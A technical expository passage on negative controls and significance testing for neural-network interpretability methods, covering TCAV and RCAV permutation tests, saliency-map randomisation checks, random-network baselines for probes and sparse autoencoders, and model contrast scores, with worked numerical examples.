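$$S_{C,k,l} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : s_{C,k,l}(x) \ge 0\}|}{|X_k|} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

If a step along "striped" lowers the zebra probability for 30 of 200 zebra photographs, the share of the other 170 is 0.85, so $S$ is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. The score ranges from −0.5, when every output falls, to 0.5, when none does. It resembles TCAV's score minus 0.5, except that it uses a full step and the class probability. Neither score depends on how large the changes are.

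An $S$ of 0.5 looks like strong evidence that the class depends on the concept. But a random direction can score just as high, as Pfau and colleagues show for a simple network. Suppose there are two classes and the rest of the network after layer $l$ is a single weighted sum (a linear head), so that the probability of one class is

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot f_l(x) + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. A step of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$ adds $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ to the log-odds. This number is the same for every image, and $\sigma$ always increases, so either all the probabilities rise or all of them fall.

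If $w = (2, -1)$ and the step has length 1, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ adds 0.4 to every image's log-odds, so $S$ is 0.5. The direction $(0, 1)$ subtracts 1 from them, so $S$ is −0.5. Even a direction almost at right angles to $w$, which hardly changes the output, scores 0.5 or −0.5. The scores of random directions average about zero, although none of them is close to zero.

With more classes, or more layers after layer $l$, the images can respond differently from one another, and the scores can take intermediate values. But random directions may still score well away from zero, so an analyst needs to know how far from zero they score.

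### The permutation test

Pfau and colleagues measure this by shuffling. For "red", the test works like this:

1. The analyst trains the CAV on the correctly labelled photographs and computes $S$ for the class.
2. The analyst shuffles the colour labels among the same photographs, trains a new CAV and computes its score for the same class, layer and step length.
3. The analyst repeats the shuffling 500 times, which produces 500 scores from vectors that represent no particular colour.
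4. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as large in size as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|S^{(i)}| \ge |S|\,\big].$$

If 10 of the 500 shuffled vectors score at least as high as the real one, $p$ is 0.02. Each shuffle requires retraining only the small linear classifier, not the network. At a layer where random directions score high, the real concept has to score even higher to pass the test.

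Analysts usually test several concepts at several layers, which increases the chance of a false positive. If every concept is irrelevant and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests produce one false positive on average and at least one with a probability of 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, $p$ has to be at most 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% but makes real effects easier to miss.

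With the two-class linear head, the test cannot detect any concept. Every shuffled vector scores 0.5 or −0.5, so the real vector can only tie with them and $p$ is always 1. The test never gives a false positive there, but it would also miss a hospital tag that decided every diagnosis. Deeper networks can have a milder form of this problem. If 2 of the 500 shuffled vectors reach the maximum, no concept can get below $p = 0.004$, and none will pass the corrected threshold for 20 tests. A permutation test on the average size of the change, rather than its direction, could still distinguish the real vector from the shuffled ones.

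### Why TCAV's t-test is overconfident

TCAV comes with its own significance test. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe how it works. The analyst divides a pool of random photographs into $s$ separate sets and trains one CAV per set, using the same concept photographs each time. This produces $s$ TCAV scores, and a t-test checks whether their average could be due to chance. In its simplest form, the test compares the average $\bar{T}$ with the neutral value of 0.5:

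$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{s}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores between runs.

$\hat\sigma$ measures how much the score changes when the analyst replaces the random photographs, but to judge significance, the analyst needs to know how far from 0.5 a meaningless concept would typically score. The runs share their concept photographs, so their CAVs are similar and their scores cluster, even if the concept is meaningless.

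Suppose ten runs average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A t-test against 0.5 then gives a $t$ of about 6.3 and a p-value of roughly 0.0001. Now suppose the analyst repeats the whole procedure for many meaningless concepts, and their averages scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the scatter is roughly normal, about 42% of these averages will be at least as far from 0.5 as 0.70 is. The score of 0.70 is therefore unremarkable, despite its very small p-value.

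More runs make this worse. An average of 0.54 with the same standard deviation of 0.10 gives a $t$ of 1.3 after ten runs, which is not significant, and 4 after a hundred, which is. Wenkmann and Garreau's theory suggests why the average need not settle at 0.5. They assume that the CAV converges to a fixed direction as the number $N$ of random photographs grows, and prove from this and some milder conditions that its variance shrinks roughly as $1/N$. The concept photographs help determine that direction, but the theory doesn't require them to have anything in common. Thirty unrelated pictures could therefore also produce a stable CAV, and its score can stay well away from 0.5.

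The $1/N$ rule held in experiments on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. Each experiment varied $N$ from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the procedure ten times. In most settings, the variance of the TCAV scores stopped falling or hardly fell at all as $N$ grew, although the CAVs themselves became steadier.

They attribute this to borderline images, whose slope along the settled direction is so close to zero that its sign keeps flipping. Schnoor and colleagues describe the same weakness. If 20 of 200 zebra photographs are borderline and tend to flip together, the score swings by 0.1 between runs, however precise the CAV is.

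For steadier TCAV scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random photographs each, because the variance of an average of $s$ independent runs falls as $1/s$. Analysts who need the direction itself are better off using as many random photographs as they can in a single run and taking the difference of averages, which was the most stable option for a given amount of computing. Both approaches make the results more repeatable, but they can't fix the t-test, because its error is in which variation is counted as chance.

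### Aprons and great white sharks

Pfau and colleagues compared both methods on a network trained on everyday photographs, using two pairs of a class and an irrelevant concept. They paired "apron" with colour, which shouldn't matter much because aprons come in every colour, and "great white shark" with texture. The table gives the share of tests with a significant effect.

| Control | Method | Before correction | After Bonferroni correction |
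|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and aprons | RCAV | 5% | 0% |
| Colour and aprons | TCAV | 100% | 100% |
| Texture and great white sharks | RCAV | 13% | 0% |
| Texture and great white sharks | TCAV | 100% | 100% |

TCAV with its t-test found every colour significant for aprons and every texture significant for sharks. If a test gives a significant result for every concept, a significant result for stripes would not be evidence that the model uses stripes to identify zebras.

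RCAV differs from TCAV in both its score and its test, so Pfau and colleagues also ran the permutation test with TCAV's score. This combination still gave false positives in 60% of cases, so TCAV's t-test seems to account for only part of its false-positive problem.

A permutation test should produce about 5% false positives, whatever score it uses, if the labels are meaningless. The rate here can reach 60% because the colour labels are meaningful. Red photographs differ from green ones, and the network's activations reflect the difference. The test can only reject the hypothesis that the labels are arbitrary, not the hypothesis that colour has no effect on the network's apron predictions. A real colour vector may score higher than the shuffled ones simply because it follows a direction in which activations vary a lot. For the same reason, RCAV's low rates on these controls are an experimental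 result that the mathematics does not guarantee.

RCAV takes a longer step than TCAV, but it also uses the probability instead of the logit, so the longer step may not be what makes its score better. If moving along the "red" direction raises the apron logit by 1 and every other logit by 2, the apron probability falls, yet TCAV counts the image as positive. Under TCAV, a direction that raises all the logits would look important for every class.

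### How much the controls can establish

The zeros in the table come from few tests. The paper doesn't report how many, but testing the four colours it names at each of five layers would make 20 tests for aprons, and testing the three textures would make 15 for sharks. These totals fit the percentages, since one false positive in 20 is 5% and two in 15 is 13%.

If these counts are right, the true false-positive rates are still quite uncertain. When none of $n$ independent tests gives a false positive, the upper 95% limit for the true rate is the $q$ that solves $(1-q)^n = 0.05$. This is about 14% for 20 tests and 18% for 15. Before correction, the upper limits are about 22% for aprons and 36% for sharks. The 13% rate is no evidence against RCAV, because a test with a true rate of 5% would produce two or more false positives in 15 about 17% of the time.

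The tests aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The five layers belong to one network and process the same photographs. The colour vectors also overlap, since each separates one colour from the other three. The difference from TCAV's 100% is still far too large to be explained by the small number of tests, but showing that RCAV has almost no false positives would require testing many more pairs of concepts and classes.

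The network's true sensitivity to these concepts is also unknown, and its output for a class can depend on a concept that doesn't help to recognise that class. If zigzags on a shark make it look more like a patterned fish, the shark probability will fall for most photographs, and a significant negative score will be correct. Some of TCAV's "false positives" may therefore be real, if small, effects. The coloured bars are a stronger control because Goyal and colleagues recoloured them and measured an effect of zero, but TCAV still indicated an effect. An experimenter could apply the same check here by editing the colour of aprons and running the permutation test only on networks whose output stays the same.

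Interpreting the false positive rate also requires knowing the detection rate, because RCAV's test can detect almost nothing when many random directions reach the maximum score. A good companion experiment would use networks with a planted cue of known strength and measure how often the corrected test detects it.

### P-values of exactly zero

RCAV's formula gives $p = 0$ when none of the 500 shuffled scores matches the real one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this can't be right because the correct labels are one of the possible arrangements, and their score always matches itself. Testing every arrangement would therefore give a p-value above zero, and testing only some of them can't justify a smaller one. Published p-values of this kind are typically too low by about $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of shuffles.

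The remedy is to count the real arrangement along with the shuffled ones. If $b$ of the $m$ shuffled scores are at least as large as the real one, this gives

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact when all the shuffles differ from each other and from the original labels.

The difference hardly matters for a single test at the 5% level, but it matters a great deal after a Bonferroni correction. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or just under 0.002. The threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025, so a concept passes only if no shuffled score matches it, whereas the uncorrected formula would also let it pass with one match. With more than 25 tests, the threshold is below the smallest possible p-value, so no concept can pass unless the analyst runs more shuffles.

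The uncorrected formula hides this limit because it can give $p = 0$, which is below every threshold. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 meaningless concepts with 500 shuffles each. About two of them will score higher than all their shuffled versions by chance and get $p = 0$. They will count as significant even at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005, so the correction no longer controls false positives.

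### Significant vectors that represent something else

Passing the permutation test shows that a vector behaves differently from vectors trained on shuffled labels. The vector may not represent the concept it is named after, because shuffling breaks the labels' association with both the concept and everything that correlates with it. If most of the horse photographs show grass, a "horse" CAV that mainly detects grass will still differ from the shuffled ones.

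Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how common this problem is. Their deliberately wrong CAVs, such as a "horse" CAV trained without horses, had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 to the ordinary CAVs for the same concepts. By comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", objects found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Images the researchers generated to match the "car" CAV contained stretches of road and vegetation.

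Replacing the background of each test photograph with a random image that didn't contain the concept lowered the accuracy of the ordinary classifiers from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the drop may be due to the unnatural look of the composites. The accuracy of CAVs trained with outlines of the objects was lower to begin with, at 63%, but fell only to 59%.

The difference of averages scored 54% on the altered photographs, slightly worse than the classifiers. The same method was the most stable in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments and the closest to the true direction in Pahde and colleagues'. Stability is therefore no evidence that a CAV represents the intended concept.

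Shuffled labels can't reveal this, but the wrong CAVs could serve as a stricter control. If the "horse" CAV scores no higher for a class than a CAV trained on photographs without horses, an analyst has no reason to attribute the effect to horses.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also ran a test like the shark experiment, but much larger. They calculated TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 classes of a standard ResNet50, using photographs of dogs. For the dog breeds, a small move along the dog direction raised the output about 70% of the time. Most other classes were close to the neutral 50%, although some related ones, such as the primates, were higher.

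Scores for different types of CAV differed mostly by a small constant shift across all classes. The neutral point therefore isn't exactly 0.5 for every type, so a t-test against 0.5 could give false positives for hundreds of unrelated classes. Using the irrelevant classes as the baseline would avoid this. The shift largely disappeared when the researchers made the CAVs insensitive to where in the image a feature appears. At several late layers, the scores for dog breeds didn't stand out at all, even though dogs are usually easy to detect from late layers.

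The source of the concept photographs also matters. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the same network to train CAVs for 32 concepts on two photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The classifiers detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

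Each of these CAVs could pass a permutation test within its own collection, because the test shuffles labels among a fixed set of photographs. An analyst who wants to make a general claim about rocks should repeat the test with photographs from another source.

### Random explanations as a control for faithfulness scores

Negative controls can also test the measures researchers use to grade explanations. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja applied them to methods that discover concepts automatically. These methods give each class a few concept vectors and a number for each vector's importance. To grade an explanation, researchers calculate the class outputs from the explanation alone and compare them with the network's real outputs.

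Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations whose correct ranking is known. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the activations by one weight vector per class, so these vectors make a perfect explanation, in which each vector's direction is a concept and its length is that concept's importance. They made a worse explanation by keeping the directions and choosing the importances at random, and a useless one by choosing both at random. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation the maximum score and the useless one the lowest.

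They tried this on two earlier measures and on their own, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). The table shows how often the class predicted from the explanation matched the network's prediction.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ICE-Eval can't detect wrong importances because its calculation doesn't use them. C-SHAP-Eval ranks a random explanation far above the perfect one. It trains an extra network with about a million parameters to turn the concepts into class outputs, so a good result may reflect what that network has learned and not the explanation. (A variant with a different training objective gave about 6% in all three cases.)

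SURF has no trainable parts. It multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k .$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $V_i$ contains the $K$ concept vectors for class $i$, $P(h; V_i)_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. Even with this calculation, the share of matching predictions is a poor measure because it barely changes when the importances are random (97.5% in the table). Kumar and Ahuja therefore compare the probabilities of all classes, using half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$. This distance is 0 for identical outputs and at most 1. It was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with everything random.

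They then graded seven concept-discovery methods on the same object classifier. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active directions, came closest to the network's outputs, with a distance of 0.195. HU-MCD scored 0.384, MCD 0.426 and ICE 0.628. CRAFT (0.878), ConceptShap (0.882) and CDISCO (0.932) were about as far from the network's outputs as a random explanation.

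That comparison is a little unfair to some of the methods. CRAFT's explanations predicted the same class as the network for 90.6% of the images, while random ones did so for 1.3%. If an explanation puts the classes in the right order but makes all the outputs much too small, the probabilities come out nearly equal, and the distance can be as large as for a random explanation. Most of the methods also find their concepts using only images of one class, so their outputs for the other classes are unreliable. SURF penalises this, which is fair for an explanation of the whole output but less so for one meant to cover only a single class.

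SURF works only at the last layer, where the rest of the network is a weighted sum, so it cannot evaluate methods that need testing at earlier layers, including RCAV and TCAV.

### Concept lists from Roman law

A concept bottleneck model calculates its prediction from a set of concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested whether the meaning of those concepts matters by giving such models concepts unrelated to the images. One list came from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, and another consisted of 2,500 random strings of letters. If meaning matters, a model should do badly on images of dogs and cars when its concepts are legal terms.

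With either list, models of a common recent type correctly classified more than 85% of the images in ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For one photograph, the leading concepts included "jurisprudentes", "fifth" and "handle".

The reason is simple algebra. These models first multiply the image features $f(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$ to get the concept values, then multiply those by a matrix $W_f$ to get the class outputs. Two such multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

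$$W_f\big(W_c f(x)\big) = (W_f W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x).$$

The model can reproduce an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called, as long as the concept values retain enough information about the features.

Tapli and colleagues made the first step non-linear by adding a function between two layers to set negative values to zero. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings now lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points and made it vary more between the ten training runs. But accuracy had started in the eighties, so it was still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Meaningless concepts evidently still carry much of the information needed for classification. Tapli and colleagues also warn that their models need further checks for class information hidden in the concept values.

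They propose a way to screen a concept list before training. A network trained on images and text rates how well each concept matches an image. They take the 100 best matches, convert the ratings into shares $c'_j$ that add up to one, and calculate the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{j} c'_j \log c'_j .$$

Entropy is low when a few concepts match the image much better than the rest. It reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. An entropy of $H$ is equivalent to $e^H$ equally matching concepts, which makes the averages easier to compare:

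| Concept list | ImageNet100 | CUB-200 birds | Places365 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 (39 concepts) | 4.305 (74) | 3.077 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.504 (90) | 4.491 (89) | 4.505 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.565 (96) | 4.553 (95) | 4.566 (96) |

The relevant lists have the lowest entropy on all three datasets, but the gap is narrow for the birds, even though people chose those attributes to describe them. Bird species share many attributes, so many attributes may match any one photograph fairly well. Rejecting every list with entropy above 4.0 would exclude the bird attributes as well as the Roman law list. The ratings also depend on the network that produces them, and Tapli and colleagues advise against using one threshold for all networks. An analyst can instead run a nonsense list through the same network and see how much lower the real list's entropy is.

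## Negative controls with random networks and contrasting models

Tests with irrelevant concepts or shuffled concept labels keep the network the same. An experimenter can also test a method by replacing the network and keeping the photographs the same. If a saliency map looks much the same for a trained network and one with random weights, it can't be showing what the trained network learned.

### Randomising the weights of an image classifier

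Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this check on several popular methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back to the first layers. After each stage of this cascading randomisation, they computed a new saliency map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

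| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class output for that pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the activation grids of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average slopes | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Like the gradient, but sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the layers | Map hardly changes |
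| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backprop | Map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the slope by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the slopes on the way from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies by the pixel's change | Looks similar, but the signs change |

The last two methods gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The new maps also correlated with the original when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but when they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A user who displays positive and negative scores in the same colour would miss the difference.

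These two methods multiply by the input, which explains the resemblance. A black pixel with a value of zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape.

The outlines of objects can also appear in a map when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a tiny network that slides one random 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The slope of its output $\ell$ for the pixel at position $(i,j)$ is

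$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, the nine values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel gets the same score. At the edge of a wing, some values are 1 and others 0, so the scores differ and the edge shows up in the map. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of Guided Backprop.

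Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the class labels of the training images and trained new networks on the shuffled data. (RCAV's permutation test shuffles only concept labels and leaves the network unchanged.) The new networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as the original network, those explanations could not have been showing how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

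Researchers still use the cascading check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new classifier's maps and reports that the original and randomised maps are more similar under one correlation measure than under another.

### Objections to the check

Some failures depend on how the experimenter compares the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly showed integrated gradients passes if the scores keep their signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compares eight methods and finds that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. This finding doesn't cover Guided Backprop, which modifies the gradients.

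Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend Guided Backprop on other grounds. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Even a random network responds mostly to the digit, so a correct map could highlight it both before and after training. The similarity of the two maps would then be due to the task rather than a fault in the method. They propose averaging the difference over several tasks $t$ that the same image $x$ could belong to:

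$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(e(f_t, x) - e(f', x)\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $e(f,x)$ is the saliency map, $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $f'$ is a random one.

To show that the task matters, they designed some tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image than a random one does. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object for each network. In another, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

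These results show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. They are less reassuring for someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs, because there the map hardly changed even though all the weights did. Yona and Greenfeld also rely mainly on example maps, the kind of evidence that Adebayo and colleagues wanted to replace.

A method can also pass the check for a bad reason. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM, includes the factor

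$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and $C$ is 0.0009. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is 0.01. Two maps with a correlation of 0.5 have a covariance of 0.02, and the factor is 0.51. The noise therefore looks much more sensitive to the weights, though it contains no information about either network. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which may help the plain gradient to do so well.

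They also argue that a correct map should often stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the first layers are intact and don't respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should have low scores in both maps. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. They prove that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

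Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with the originals. A map that changed completely would have been wrong, because the network still behaved partly as before.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation check with a test that blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of a photograph one after another and measured how far the class output fell. Guided Backprop did clearly better than the plain gradient on this test, the reverse of their order in the randomisation check. Blurring creates unnatural images, so the test can't show which ranking is right. But the disagreement supports their recommendation to treat randomisation as a yes-or-no test and not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

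### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the situations shown. The scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

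*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published in December 2025 and since revised, applies the name "dead salmon" to findings of this kind in neural networks. The researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones, which erased everything it had learned. They then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, passing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

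A correction for multiple tests would remove the individual correlations, as it does for the salmon. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because reviews that contain "awful" really do differ from reviews that contain "wonderful", and some of that difference remains after the reviews pass through random layers. The accuracy therefore does not show that the network computes sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised networks and see how often they match the real one. The p-value comes from the same $(b+1)/(m+1)$ formula as in a permutation test, except that $m$ now counts random networks instead of shuffles. The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on each of three tasks:

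- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers were significantly better at telling nouns, verbs and other word types apart, and their advantage was much smaller than when the comparison was with a simple baseline.
- **Places:** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word vectors that enter the first layer already gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers kept it slightly higher. The difference in the final layers was highly significant.

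The control therefore removed one discovery and reduced the other two. The difference for places was small but still significant because the random networks varied so little.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger test might have detected it. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, so no layer could have passed.

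### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a network's activations, called latents, and researchers hope that each one represents something people can understand. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually writes a description of each one. To grade a description, a language model uses it to judge whether the words marked in each example are the ones that activate the latent.

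Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of these models. For one random version, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For another, they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. Another used the models' weights from before training.

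In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the random networks' latents scored about as well as those of the trained networks' latents. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so that nothing in the input identified the word.

The latents in the random networks were apparently easy to describe because many of them stood for a single word. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. In the trained networks, the spread grew from early to late layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not grow. A description such as "the word 'river'" can therefore be correct and get a high score without revealing anything the network learned.

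In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and instead randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions of the latents were random and fixed. In another, a fixed random pattern determined which inputs activated each latent. In the third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

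| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with movable directions can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to some learned direction, while two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations used in the main experiments typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This version's good scores are therefore weaker evidence than those of the other two. Korznikov and colleagues report that all three versions remained competitive.

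They also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the designs accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth design recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where all directions were equally common. Researchers would have seen little sign of these failures in the measures they usually report.

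### What each random network can rule out

Randomising all the weights is only one option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, and they suit different claims.

| Control | What stays the same | What a clearly better result on the trained network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input data | The architecture and data are enough to produce the finding |
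| Random layers above trained word vectors | Also the word vectors | The finding was already present in the word vectors |
| One block of layers reinitialised | All other learned weights | The finding would appear without what that block learned |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Early training was enough to produce the finding |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any mixture of the neurons would do as well as the original neurons |

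Each control has limitations. A block may contribute to a finding even if the finding survives reinitialising that block, because other parts of the network can do the same job. A late checkpoint may already have learned what the analyst is studying, so a correct finding would appear in the control too. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons but not linear probes, because a probe's weights can be rotated to match.

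An untrained network is often too easy a control. A "horse" CAV that mostly detects grass will beat it, because a trained network distinguishes grass from other surfaces far better than a random one. Similarly, a saliency method passes if its maps depend on the weights in any way, even if they highlight the wrong things.

Heap and colleagues found that trained networks were more similar to random networks with weights matched to theirs in size than to the networks from before training. They suggest that training changes the size of the weights, so a difference between a trained and an untrained network may partly reflect weight size rather than anything the trained network has learned to recognise.

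### Two trained networks and the same images

A harder control is another trained network that uses different features of the same image. Yang and Kim trained two such networks on the same BAM images, $f_o$ with object labels and $f_s$ with scene labels. Objects affect the predictions of $f_o$ more, so a sound method should give a dog more weight when explaining $f_o$ than when explaining $f_s$.

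Yang and Kim first calculate the average score in the region $c$ that the object covers. With the scores $e_i$ of a saliency map scaled from 0 to 1, and with $I_{c,i}$ equal to 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 outside it, this is

$$g_c(f,x) = \frac{\sum_i I_{c,i}\, e_i(f,x)}{\sum_i I_{c,i}}.$$

Averaging $g_c$ over correctly classified images gives $G_c(f)$. The **model contrast score** (MCS) is the difference between a network $f_1$ for which the object matters more and a network $f_2$ for which it matters less:

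$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2).$$

The **input dependence rate** (IDR) uses only the scene network. The dog should matter less than the piece of scenery it hides, so the region should get a lower score with the dog ($x_{+}$) than without it ($x_{-}$). IDR is the share of the $n$ image pairs in which it does:

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[g_c(f_s, x_{+}) < g_c(f_s, x_{-})\big].$$

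The **input independence rate** (IIR) uses a patch $\delta$ that has almost no effect on the network's output. Yang and Kim start with a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels until the logits with and without the patch nearly match, while keeping the dog recognisable. In one example, the patch changed the list of logits by a distance of 0.2, compared with a total length of 31.9. IIR is the share of images in which the region's score changes by less than a threshold $t$, which they set to 10%:

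$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g_c(f, x+\delta) - g_c(f,x)|}{g_c(f,x)} < t\right].$$

Suppose a method gives these average scores for the same region of four images, all for one scene network:

| Image | With the dog | Without the dog | With the ineffective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

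The dog's average score is 0.30. If its average is 0.75 for the object network, MCS is 0.45. The region scores lower with the dog than without it in images A, B and D, so IDR is 75%, and image C is a false positive. The patch changes the score by 4% in A, 50% in B, 3% in C and 40% in D, so IIR is 50%.

### Why a map of zeros must fail

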